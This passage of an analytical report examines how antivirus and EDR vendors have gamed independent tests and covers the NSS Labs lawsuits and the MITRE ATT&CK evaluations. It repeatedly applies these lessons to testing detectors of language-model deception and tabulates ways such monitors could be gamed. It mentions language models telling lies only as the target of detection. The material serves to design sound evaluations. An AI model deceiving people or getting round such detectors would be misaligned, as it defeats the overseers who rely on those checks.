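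CrowdStrike and NSS Labs eventually settled on confidential terms. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that, as part of the settlement, NSS apologised for publishing inaccurate results and said it had not properly configured Falcon "with prevention capabilities enabled". Because NSS negotiated this apology to end a lawsuit, it is weak evidence of what happened in the laboratory. No outsider examined the logs in public, so buyers never learned how good Falcon had been in early 2017.

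### NSS Labs sues the vendors and AMTSO

Before that settlement, on 18 September 2018, NSS had filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. NSS alleged that CrowdStrike had gathered vendors at the same RSA Conference in February 2017, where they agreed to have AMTSO adopt a testing standard and to boycott any tester who did not follow it. In May 2018, AMTSO adopted its Testing Protocol Standard, which requires testers to notify vendors of a test. According to NSS, a Symantec representative had emailed members three days earlier to say that Symantec would not deal with testers who ignored the standard.

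NSS belonged to AMTSO, and one of its employees had served on the group that wrote the Standard. NSS complained that testers were a small minority and could easily be outvoted. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Symantec, CrowdStrike, ESET, AMTSO* reports NSS's claim that AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and SKD Labs had also spoken against adopting the Standard. AMTSO denied all of NSS's allegations and said that vendors and testers had developed the rules together.

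The legal argument was largely about how strictly the court should treat the alleged boycott. American courts condemn some agreements "per se", without studying their effects, because such agreements almost always harm competition. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which requires evidence of harm in a defined market. AMTSO claimed an exemption from per se treatment under a 2004 law, which covers standards bodies whose procedures meet certain conditions, including a balance of interests.

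In June 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to presume that AMTSO qualified, though it did not support NSS's whole case. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members, and the department argued that a dominant group can outvote a minority without reaching real consensus. It wanted AMTSO to prove with evidence that its procedures were balanced. AMTSO responded with a separate argument, that the case should fail because AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard.

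The judge largely agreed with AMTSO. The *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 13 August 2019, dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS to amend it. The judge found that NSS had not shown that AMTSO joined any boycott, or tied ESET, which had voted against the Standard, to the alleged plot. NSS had also failed to define the relevant markets or show that the vendors had power in them. Since NSS was still testing without giving notice, the adoption of a voluntary standard had not by itself injured the company. The judge acknowledged possible factual questions about AMTSO's exemption but did not need to resolve them.

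CrowdStrike had already left the case by settling. On 3 December 2019 NSS dropped the rest "without prejudice", which meant it could sue again. NSS Labs (2019) said it did so because AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced, and vendors were working better with testers. Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec, called the outcome a win and pointed out that NSS had withdrawn in response to a new motion to dismiss. AMTSO then asked for its legal fees. In April 2020 the judge refused because AMTSO had made the relevant motion conditional on an event that never occurred (Docket Navigator, *Antitrust Report*, 2020).

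NSS closed later in 2020. A firm of the same name is testing products again in 2026 and has a methodology for AI. No court decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott or whether giving them notice of tests was harmful.

### Is advance notice cheating?

NSS compared a vendor that knows how a test will work to a student who has seen the questions and answers before an exam. In a statement on the lawsuit, AMTSO answered that its Standard does not require testers to give vendors "answers". A tester that tells some vendors more than others must disclose this in its report. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs lawsuit takes aim at CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET* quotes AMTSO as saying that vendors get notice so they can review the test plan and point out problems in its design.

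A test plan under the Standard is more like a syllabus than a stolen exam, because it describes the types of threat and where the samples come from but need not identify any files. NSS put its own methodology in the public domain, as Dhanraj and Skybakmoen (2017) state in presenting its report on Cylance, and it told CrowdStrike about the public test several weeks ahead. It therefore cannot reasonably have objected to every kind of advance knowledge.

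But advance notice can be too specific. If a vendor learns that a test will consist of eight particular attack techniques, it can write a rule for each and improve nothing else. Learning that the test will use last week's ransomware is less of a problem, because the vendor can prepare mainly by getting better at detecting new ransomware, which is what buyers want. Vendors also learn the test date, so one that runs part of its product on its own servers could make it more sensitive for that week, or have staff watch the test machines. The Standard forbids changes meant to affect the result, but a tester may be unable to see them.

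NSS's own record gives some support to AMTSO's argument about errors. If NSS's apology was accurate, checking Falcon's settings before the test would have prevented the central mistake. SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* reports that Tony Anscombe of ESET complained in 2018 that NSS had never publicly corrected all the errors in its 2017 results, despite agreeing to. Corrections made after publication may not reach buyers who have already decided.

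But notice alone would not have been enough. CrowdStrike knew about the public test and declined to help. A vendor that expects a poor result can do the same and later blame the configuration. A tester can also catch many errors without revealing anything before the test. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* explains that after the test, vendors may review the samples they missed, but the laboratory makes the final decision on what counts as malware.

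Vendors need to check the installation and settings before a test, but they can wait until afterwards to see and challenge individual cases. The same timing would also suit deception detectors. A vendor has to know which model the tester will use, because a probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's. It doesn't need to know which lies the model will tell, and knowing them in advance would let it train the probe on them.

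### Licences that forbid testing

A tester also needs a copy of the product. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from letting third parties use Falcon and prohibited "any competitive analysis" of it. NSS alleged that many vendors had similar clauses, some of which required the vendor's permission for any test. Such a clause lets a vendor choose who tests its product and, if the vendor can also forbid publication, which results are published.

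The Delaware court came closest to ruling on these terms. CrowdStrike argued that NSS had induced Constellation to break its contract. The judge saw no evidence that NSS knew of Constellation's terms, and added that any breach was Constellation's and had already happened, so an order could not prevent it. The decision gives testers only limited reassurance, because the court was considering an emergency request to block publication and did not have a full record. A tester who has read the licence also could not plead ignorance as NSS did, and the customer who supplies the copy could still be liable for damages.

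The judge also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 when weighing the public interest. The Act voids form-contract terms that restrict a party from assessing a product's performance. He treated it as evidence that the public values such assessments, but did not hold that it voided CrowdStrike's clause. The Act might not apply to a licence that a large company negotiates individually, and NSS was not a party to Constellation's contract. The California case settled nothing further, because NSS gave no specific facts about Symantec's or ESET's licences.

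Vendors can enforce these clauses without winning in court. In 2016 Sophos posted a video of a test it had run comparing its product with Cylance's, using a copy of Cylance's product from a reseller. Sophos says Cylance threatened the reseller with "retribution" over the licence, and Sophos took the video down because the reseller feared a lawsuit. A vendor whose product depends on its servers may also be able to switch off a tester's copy, as NSS accused CrowdStrike of doing.

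The industry publicly supported more freedom to test than its contracts allowed. In its February 2017 statement, which Sophos (2017) endorsed, AMTSO supported testers' right to test any available product "without limitation", provided they followed its draft standards. *Sophos Principles of Third-Party Testing* later asked vendors to remove "arbitrary and excessive restrictions" on testing and publishing. Yet in its dispute with Cylance, Sophos had complained that Cylance's public demonstrations violated the licences of the products Cylance tested, including Sophos's own.

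## How have vendors gamed security tests?

A tester who obtains a copy of a product still has to check whether it behaves as it does for customers. The vendor may have specially prepared that copy or programmed the product to recognise a test. The vendor may also have seen the test samples beforehand, supplied them itself, or asked for settings that nobody else uses. Even after a fair test, it can leave the unfavourable results out of its advertising.

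Corrons and Zwienenberg (2016), in *Anti-malware testing undercover*, give the widest collection of examples. They worked for the antivirus vendors Panda Security and ESET, relied partly on what testers told them, and did not name the culprits. The evidence is stronger for the 2015 cases against two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, because three laboratories publicly endorsed the findings.

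### A special build for the laboratory

Qihoo's antivirus product contained four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One was Qihoo's own, called QVM, and another came from Bitdefender. AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin compared the products Qihoo submitted for testing with those it gave the public. Every submitted product had Bitdefender's engine on and QVM off by default. As far as the laboratories could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite default settings.

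The three labs announced this on 30 April 2015 in a joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. They wrote that, in all their test data, the customers' configuration gave considerably less protection and was more likely to raise false alarms. They revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. The loss was substantial because Qihoo and Tencent had both finished in AV-TEST's top six in March, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015).

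Qihoo first told the laboratories only about smaller changes, admitting that it had switched on detection of cracked software and directed the product's online lookups to servers nearer the laboratories. It confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that the company publicly denied supplying a different version and withdrew from all three laboratories' tests. MQL5 quotes the company as saying that it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the product. Qihoo also blamed cultural differences, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

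Qihoo's denial is defensible only if "version" means the program and not its settings, since a customer could switch the engines by hand. But the laboratories pointed out that most customers never change the settings. If Qihoo had openly declared the configuration, it is odd that the laboratories had to ask several times.

Later results suggest how much the choice of engine could matter. AV-Test's *Qihoo 360* lists two protection scores for the same release in October 2017: 1 out of 6 with the default engine, and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines. The 2015 releases were different, so these scores don't measure the earlier gap. The same record shows that the punishment was short. AV-Test was again publishing results for a Qihoo product by August 2015, with the engines named, and certifying one by February 2016.

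Testers can guard against special builds by getting the product the way a customer does. Downloading it from the vendor's website is not always enough, because some of Qihoo's special builds were on pages the laboratories called "ostensibly public" (also quoted in Cluley, *Revealed*). An anonymous purchase in the vendor's main market would probably have exposed the difference between the test and customer versions, but it would not expose a product that changes after installation. Corrons and Zwienenberg explain that a vendor whose product depends on its servers can see which files a machine holds and which web addresses it visits. The vendor can then change the product's behaviour for one licence key or one range of internet addresses.

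### Recognising the test

When the laboratories confronted Qihoo, it accused its rivals Baidu and Tencent of similar conduct. The laboratories found flags carrying the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, but Qihoo's own products contained similar flags. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reports that the laboratories dismissed the complaint because the flags had legitimate purposes and could even put the products at a disadvantage. At that point, however, the laboratories had checked only their protection tests.

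AV-Test then examined its performance tests, which measure how much a product slows a computer down. Its chief executive, Andreas Marx, explained in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that Tencent's performance had improved suspiciously from one month to the next. The laboratory discovered that Tencent's scanner skipped every program in the benchmark, recognising them by file name, such as "AcroRd32.exe" for Adobe's PDF reader. Each month the list of exempt names grew by exactly the programs that AV-Test would use next. When the laboratory renamed the programs, Tencent's performance fell significantly. Renaming a program doesn't change the work it does, so this was strong evidence that Tencent's good scores depended on the names.

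In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes, Virus Bulletin's chief of operations, suggests that Tencent kept its list current using data its software sent back to the company. He says the software sent so much that a laboratory could hardly keep anything secret. The exemptions also endangered customers, because malware with an exempted file name would escape scanning too. On 4 May the three laboratories revoked Tencent's 2015 awards and promised stricter controls. Tencent had earlier explained the flags to the laboratories' satisfaction, but no public reply to the second finding has come to light.

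An anonymous purchase would not have helped here, because the laboratories said that all recent public versions contained the optimisations (announcement reproduced in Cluley, 2015, *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*). A commenter there, "drsolly", blamed the laboratories instead, arguing that they could have given the files random names in seconds. He had a point, but a vendor could still recognise a program by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Skipping a file by hash is much safer for customers than skipping it by name, because malware can't easily match the fingerprint of a harmless program. But if the vendor skipped only the benchmark's programs, the speed score would still be misleading for everything else on the computer.

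In 1997 McAfee accused its competitor Dr Solomon's of building a "cheat mode" into its scanner. After finding eleven different infections, the scanner automatically switched on its heuristics (Virus Bulletin, 1997). McAfee knew of no customer with that many infections on one machine, but a reviewer's collection would have hundreds. Dr Solomon's answered that a heavily infected computer needed stronger protection and that any user could turn the feature on.

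Jakub Kaminski, the magazine's technical editor, conceded that the design was more useful in reviews than in real life, but thought it silly to condemn a method that detected more viruses. His argument leaves out false alarms. The scanner would never have reached eleven infections in a test on only clean files, so it could have achieved the detection rate of a sensitive setting with the false alarm rate of an ordinary one.

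Modern tests that expose a clean machine to one threat at a time would not set off this switch, but products can still recognize a test by other signs. Some laboratories name each malware file after its hash, and Corrons and Zwienenberg report products that detected a file under such a name but missed it under a normal one. Random names prevent this, but they don't hide the laboratory's internet address or its routine. If a laboratory always runs its tests in the same order, a vendor can work out when the false alarm test begins and hold back doubtful detections until it is over.

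### Tuning to known samples

A vendor can game a test without recognising it if it already knows the samples. According to Corrons and Zwienenberg, vendors responded to tests that scanned millions of inactive files by adding crude signatures for huge batches of them, which raised scores without protecting anyone. Many testers also used the default attacks in Metasploit, a well-known attack toolkit, to measure protection against exploits. A vendor can easily write detections for those defaults. This is hard to call cheating, because some criminals use Metasploit and a product should detect it, but the score exaggerates how well the product would do against other exploits.

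Vendors have asked testers to sell them a collection of samples before the test. Corrons and Zwienenberg also describe an arrangement in which paying vendors receive a large set of files and know that the tester will choose the test samples from it. The tester can then truthfully say that nobody received the exact test set.

Laboratories responded by using fresh samples and letting vendors examine the ones they missed only after the test. Vendors can still get errors corrected. In one test of 21 vendors' products, AV-Comparatives received 38 disputes from nine vendors and accepted 25.

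Fresh samples can still leak during a test. Suppose vendor Z licenses its engine and online lookup service to vendor A, and the laboratory tests A's product first. Z can see on its servers which files A's product missed and add detections before the laboratory tests Z's product. Testing both products at the same time would remove most of that advantage.

### Supplying the samples

Some vendors have asked testers to compare products using samples that the vendor provides. Cylance, for example, gave a potential customer 48 files, seven of which turned out not to be working malware. A rival that detected the other 41 and correctly ignored those seven would have scored 85%, against Cylance's 100%. In SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples*, Chad Skipper of Cylance denies that the company intentionally misled anyone, but the files would have the same effect on the ranking whether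 or not it did.

Košinár, Malcho and colleagues, in *AV Testing Exposed*, work out the general case. Let R be the share of real malware that a product detects, J the share of junk files that it flags, and B the share of junk in the test set. The product's measured score is then

R′ = R(1 − B) + JB

If 8% of the files in a test set are junk, a careful product that detects 99% of malware and flags 10% of junk scores 0.99 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08, or 91.9%. An aggressive product that detects only 95% of malware but flags 80% of junk scores 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.08, or 93.8%. The aggressive product scores higher whenever junk exceeds about 5.4% of the set. This arithmetic holds even though Košinár and his co-authors worked for ESET, which had an interest in blaming bad samples.

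A vendor can exploit a test if the tester uses the vendor's own engine to decide which files are malicious. Corrons and Zwienenberg describe how the vendor could create harmless files, "detect" them and submit them to the tester, so that every competitor appears to miss them. The laboratory can counter this by collecting its own samples and checking that each one is working malware. But checking files one by one doesn't catch a biased selection. A vendor can submit clean programs that it knows a competitor wrongly flags, which would pass any check but inflate that competitor's false alarm count.

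### Settings no customer would run

A vendor may ask a laboratory to test its product in an unusual mode. *VB100 comparative review on Windows 8.1 Pro 64-bit* (Hawes, 2015) reports that the developers of PC Matic asked Virus Bulletin to test the product's whitelisting, which blocks programs unless they are on an approved list. The product caught 99.97% of the WildList malware when a program tried to open the files, but it raised 840 false alarms on just under 700,000 clean files. It got no award. The developers made their request openly, so this was not cheating, but the product would have looked excellent if the test had measured only detection.

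Most laboratories now test with default settings, at least for consumer products. This stops a vendor from asking for a special configuration, but a vendor can still choose its defaults with the test in mind. Corrons and Zwienenberg report that several well-known vendors did so and then advised customers, sometimes through messages in the product, to change the settings for better protection. Default settings can also distort a comparison between honest vendors. Harley's example is "possibly unwanted" programs, which some products ignore unless the user chooses to block them.

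### Publishing only the good results

One tester told Corrons and Zwienenberg that vendors had asked for a private test that would become public only if they did well. If a vendor's product would pass half of all such tests, commissioning four would give it about a 94% chance of at least one pass to advertise, and buyers who see it won't know about the failures. Corrons and Zwienenberg also quote vendors' threats to sue a well-known tester over publishing results. They describe a vendor that failed a certification, offered a large sum for it, was refused, and then got one from a different tester.

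Vendors and their competitors can quote published results selectively. In December 2015, according to Sophos, AV-Test gave Cylance's product 5.5 out of 6 for protection but counted 26 false positives, when the average was three. A vendor could quote the protection score while a competitor quoted the false positives. Vendors' claims of "100%" in evaluations by MITRE, an American non-profit, raise a similar problem.

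Laboratories publish false alarms alongside detection rates, and announcing tests in advance makes a missing result easier to notice, but neither practice reveals a private test. Laboratories also leave out information themselves. Virus Bulletin's April 2015 review mentions only that products from Qihoo and Tencent were among those submitted that "did not make their way to the final report". It doesn't explain why, so a reader who had missed the news could not have told whether a product had been caught cheating or had crashed.

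### The same methods in a test of deception detectors

A deception detector's vendor could use all of these methods, but two of them would be harder to identify as cheating. The first is tuning to known samples. An antivirus vendor has to write a signature for a file, but a probe can learn a benchmark's stock phrases by accident if the benchmark was in its training data. Testing on new cases exposes this whether or not anyone intended it. Such cases are harder to get than new malware, which attackers produce every day, because there is no steady supply of verified lies by language models.

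The second is a special build for the tester. A vendor usually has to fit its probe to the model the tester will use. This is normal installation if every customer gets the same service, with the same amount of training data and expert attention. If only the tester gets that service, the vendor has done roughly what Qihoo did.

No one has published an independent test of a commercial deception detector, so the last column below is inferred from the antivirus cases.

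| Way of gaming | Antivirus example | Likely form in a deception detector |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a different build | Qihoo's submitted products used Bitdefender's engine | The tester's copy sends doubtful answers to a second language model for review, while the customers' copy has only the probe |
| Recognising the test | Tencent's scanner skipped AV-Test's benchmark programs | The product recognises a benchmark's prompts or the tester's licence key and changes its alert threshold |
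| Tuning to known samples | Vendors wrote detections for Metasploit's default attacks | The vendor trains the probe on the public benchmark that the tester uses to score it |
| Supplying the samples | Cylance gave a potential customer 48 files, some of them broken | The vendor provides the lies, or a model trained to tell them, after building its probe on the same material |
| Using settings no customer would run | Qihoo switched on extra detections for the laboratories | The vendor sets a threshold that catches nearly every lie but would bury a customer in false alarms |
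| Publishing only favourable results | Vendors asked for private tests to become public only if they did well | The vendor reports a high AUROC for one model and one kind of lie, and omits the false positive rate and the other models it tried |

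## How does adversary emulation test EDR products, and why did large vendors leave?

A test that counts blocked files covers only part of what an EDR product should do. An intruder with an employee's stolen password may log in normally, explore the network with the administrative tools already on the computer, and copy documents to an outside server, all without using a malicious file. A system administrator might do any one of those things for good reasons, so an EDR product has to recognise the sequence. Testing this requires carrying out an intrusion from start to finish.

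Adversary emulation tests EDR products by re-enacting the documented behaviour of a known attacker. The American non-profit MITRE runs the best-known series of such tests, the ATT&CK Evaluations. MITRE (2018) announced the first results, for seven vendors' EDR products, in November 2018. One of the seven vendors was CrowdStrike, which had sued NSS Labs the year before to stop it from publishing a test. CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch praised MITRE's approach because it "goes beyond anti-malware testing".

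### The ATT&CK catalogue

ATT&CK is MITRE's free catalogue of how attackers behave, compiled largely from published reports of real intrusions. A "tactic" is an attacker's goal, such as stealing passwords, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. For example, the tactic "Impact" includes the technique "Data Encrypted for Impact", which ransomware uses to lock a company's files. The part of the catalogue that covers company networks had 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 172 attacker groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

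The catalogue lets testers, vendors and buyers use the same name for the same behaviour. But unlike the viruses on the WildList, many techniques are not malicious in themselves. *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024), by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, gives the example of launching a Unix shell, the window in which administrators type commands. A product that raised an alert whenever a shell was launched would always detect the technique, but its users would soon stop reading the alerts.

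### From a real attacker to a test

Adversary emulation starts with the choice of an attacker. For the 2023 round, MITRE chose Turla, a Russia-based espionage group, because of its stealth, its relevance to many industries, and the amount of public reporting on its methods (MITRE, 2023). The approach is limited because testers can only re-enact attackers whom investigators have already caught and described. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that attacks on Apple's macOS were hard to emulate because so little about them was public. A tester who wanted to emulate a deceptive model would have the same difficulty.

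MITRE's staff then turn the reports into an emulation plan, a script for the whole intrusion. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that one team builds imitations of the group's tools and sets up a network to attack, while another works out what traces each action leaves and what a product should detect. The detection part of the Turla test had 19 steps, which MITRE divided into 143 sub-steps, and a separate protection part had 129 more, according to *MITRE, MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK* (Valderhaug, 2024), a presentation by an engineer at Palo Alto Networks.

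Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test" because vendors know which group of attackers to expect. They can look up the group's techniques and check their products against each one. This work helps customers if that group, or one that behaves like it, attacks them. But the test result is weaker evidence of how a product handles attackers the vendor did not study.

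### The run and the detection categories

Palo Alto Networks' *2022 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations Results* (2022) reports that MITRE spent the first two days of that year's evaluation on detection and required vendors to turn off their products' prevention features. Otherwise, a product that stopped the intruder at the first step would have had nothing left to detect. Cylance had also switched off defences when it compared its product with rivals', but MITRE imposes the same rule on every vendor and tests protection separately.

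MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE subsidiary that ran the programme for several years, writes in *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* that testers work with each vendor separately during the run to establish how its product can detect the attacker's behaviour. This makes misconfiguration, the fault for which NSS Labs apologised to CrowdStrike, much less likely, but it also gives the product expert attention that few customers could afford.

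MITRE gives each sub-step one of five results. The table follows the 2025 definitions as Sophos summarises them, with an invented example of an intruder encrypting a company's files.

| Result | What the product did | Example of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Raised an alert that identified the method | "Data Encrypted for Impact" |
| Tactic | Raised an alert that identified the aim but not the method | "Impact" |
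| General | Raised an alert that something was suspicious | "Suspicious program" |
| None | Raised no alert | No alert |
| Not assessed | Technical or other limits prevented an assessment | Not applicable |

"Analytic coverage" is the share of sub-steps with any of the first three results. Earlier rounds also had a Telemetry category for activity that the product recorded without raising an alert. Such records help an investigator who already suspects an intrusion, but they don't warn anyone. MITRE Engenuity (2024) dropped the category that year.

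After the first detection run, vendors have a day to change their products' configuration, and CyberScoop reports that they may also add new detection logic. MITRE records the results of this "Configuration Change" run separately. A large improvement in the second run shows that the product can detect the behaviour once its makers know what to look for. The first run is a better guide to how the product would handle an unexpected intrusion.

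MITRE publishes all this without scores or rankings, and there is a reasonable argument for that. A ranking needs weights, such as how many false alarms count as much as one missed sub-step, and a bank with analysts on duty all night would choose different weights from a small manufacturer. The website has let readers compare vendors side by side since 2020, but they have to decide how much the differences matter. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many security staff struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE doesn't indicate which outcomes are better.

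### False alarms and alert volume

According to Valderhaug's slides, the evaluations through 2023 were not designed to address noise or false positives. Antivirus laboratories had long tested for false alarms, and MITRE added harmless background activity to its 2024 evaluation and measured false positives too.

The three scenarios in the 2024 round were a LockBit ransomware attack, a CL0P ransomware attack, and an attack on macOS with malware like that used by North Korea (MITRE, 2024). Booth told CyberScoop that some products had a higher false positive rate than detection rate, and that some detected 100% of the attack but had a false positive rate of 90%. If a product of the second kind examined equal numbers of malicious and harmless actions, about 53% of its alerts would be correct. On a real network, harmless actions vastly outnumber malicious ones, so almost all of its alerts would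 be false.

The number of alerts also varied widely. Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation To The True Cost* found that one vendor's product produced more than a million alerts over the three scenarios. One product produced over 5,000 alerts marked high or critical, while others produced fewer than ten. Forrester also estimated the cost of storing the alerts if LockBit hit 10,000 computers, assuming one kilobyte per alert and $0.30 per gigabyte. The estimates ranged from $0.006 to about $471, which works out at two alerts per computer for the quietest product and roughly 157,000 for the noisiest. Even $471 is trivial for a company with 10,000 computers, and the time people spend reading the alerts is a much bigger burden.

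In 2025 MITRE emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. MITRE (2025) describes the round as its first to include attacks on cloud services. The Scattered Spider scenario covered Windows, Linux and Amazon's cloud. Sophos counts 62 sub-steps in that scenario and 28 in the Mustang Panda one.

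The evaluation also included seven protection tests, according to Forrester. One contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos wrongly blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, in which an attacker tampered with the systems that verify users' identities, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. The testers' complete record of their actions did not settle whether a product should have blocked them.

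Forrester noted that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds. The products with fewer detections did not necessarily detect less activity, because they grouped related events into one case. Analysts may never see some of the other vendors' low-priority alerts.

### How vendors reach "100%"

Since MITRE declares no winner, vendors publish their own interpretations of the results. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several 2025 participants advertised 100% rates in particular categories. It also quotes Forrester's Allie Mellen, who warned after the 2024 round that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only the favourable results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a contest rather than a chance to improve.

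One way for a vendor to reach 100% is to choose which run to report. Sophos advertises 100% detection in 2025, and a footnote limits the claim to the Configuration Change run. The footnote is accurate, and the page also discloses that 86 of the 90 detections reached the Technique level. But someone who read only the headline would not learn how the product performed before Sophos adjusted it, or that it blocked harmless activity in the false positive test. CrowdStrike's *5 Things to Know About the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* claims 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives for the same round. The two products have the same headline detection figure, but they look quite different in Forrester's account of their alerts and false positives.

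Vendors can also choose what to count. CrowdStrike (2023) claimed 100% analytic detection "across all steps" of the Turla test and labelled this its own analysis. If a vendor counts a step as detected when its product raises any alert during it, a product that raised one alert in each of the 19 steps could claim 100% while detecting 19 of the 143 sub-steps, or 13%. This example is extreme and is not meant to describe CrowdStrike's result. Techzine reports that in 2023 only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft reached 100% by a more generous reading that counted recorded activity even without an alert.

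Vendors can also dispute how to count sub-steps that MITRE could not assess. If a product detected 80 of 90 sub-steps and MITRE could not assess four of the remaining ten, its coverage is 80 out of 86, or 93%. A rival that counts the four as misses will put it at 89%. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* accuses some vendors of counting such sub-steps as misses and of inventing flattering measures such as "Best Signal-to-Noise Ratio". Cynet sells a competing product, but readers can check the arithmetic.

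The most damaging method is to configure a product for MITRE's criteria. Techzine reported that some vendors did this in 2024, using settings that turned all kinds of background noise into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. Readers could see this only if they looked beyond the detection figures to the false positive figures.

### How many vendors took part

Published counts for the earlier rounds disagree, so the figures below come from MITRE's own announcements.

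| Results published | Attackers emulated | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | APT3 (China) | 12 |
| 2020 | APT29 (Russia) | 21 |
| 2021 | Carbanak and FIN7 (criminal groups) | 29 |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider (criminal) and Sandworm (Russia) | 30 |
| 2023 | Turla (Russia) | 30 |
| 2024 | LockBit and CL0P ransomware, North Korean macOS malware | 19 |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider (criminal) and Mustang Panda (China) | 11 |

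MITRE (2022) gives 12 vendors for the APT29 round, but MITRE (2020) lists 21 by name, so 12 is probably a mistake. For 2023, AMTSO's *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2023) lists 31 vendors, MITRE names 30, and Sophos' *Results from the 2023 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations* (2023) gives 29. These counts probably differ because, according to Valderhaug's slides, 31 vendors entered and Check Point and Cisco then chose not to have their results published. MITRE's announcement omits Cisco but still includes Check Point, which may have pulled out later. If Valderhaug is right, vendors could see their results before deciding whether to make them public.

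The number of participating vendors fell more in 2024 than in 2025, the year of the widely reported withdrawals. Mergers explain little of the 2024 drop, though Symantec and Carbon Black, which entered separately in 2023, now have the same owner, Broadcom. Only eight of the 19 vendors in the 2024 round returned in 2025. CrowdStrike came back after skipping 2024, and Acronis and Cyberani brought the total to 11.

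### Why Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks left

Microsoft announced its decision on 13 June 2025. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the decision would let the company "focus all our resources on the Secure Future Initiative", its internal security programme, and on new products. He also said the evaluations had helped improve Microsoft's software. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), SentinelOne said it wanted to put its engineers on "customer-focused initiatives", and Palo Alto Networks said it wanted to speed up "critical platform innovations". None of the three companies criticised the test in these statements.

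Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told the magazine that he was in close contact with all three companies. He accepted that taking part required a lot of staff time. He said that MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and had perhaps gone too far. He also said that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, a vendor that planned to enter in 2026, said that measuring alert volume and adding a cloud scenario created extra burdens.

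Others thought the evaluations had become a marketing exercise. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called them "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity without making customers safer. CrowdStrike took part that year and advertised its 100% score.

Staff time is a believable reason for leaving, but probably not the only one, because Palo Alto Networks has since joined a demanding new test by SE Labs. Clancy's explanation that the 2025 test was too hard fits poorly with the average result, which Techzine reports was almost 100%, compared with 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. However, each round emulates different attackers, so the years are not strictly comparable. The 2025 average may also be high because vendors that expected to do badly stayed away, though nobody outside the three companies knows how their products would have done.

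### What voluntary participation does to the results

Techzine reports that about two-thirds of the 2024 participants detected less than half of the attack and that the weaker ones had left by 2025. Their departure could raise the average score without any product improving. Suppose ten products detect 95% of an attack and ten detect 45%, for an average of 70%. If eight of the weaker ones withdraw, the average rises to about 87%. A buyer comparing the two years will think the industry has improved, and a vendor that scores 87% will look average even though it is well above the original average of 70%.

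But a buyer can't assume that an absent product is bad. SentinelOne detected 108 of 109 sub-steps in 2022, and Palo Alto Networks had its perfect score a year later. When nearly every large vendor took part, staying away was embarrassing and might have suggested that a company had something to hide. After three large vendors left with respectable explanations, others could follow with little damage to their reputations.

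Voluntary participation also gives vendors influence over the test. Vendors paid for the 2020, 2022 and 2023 evaluations, according to MITRE's announcements. If vendors leave because they dislike a new measurement, the tester loses income as well as coverage. MITRE's 2024 call for participants announced that the test would include false positive rates and background noise, so vendors knew this when they decided whether to enter, and the number of participants fell from 30 to 19. The timing doesn't prove that vendors left for that reason, but it illustrates the risk for a tester of deception detectors, who would want to measure false alarms from the start and would have far fewer potential participants.

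### New tests in 2026

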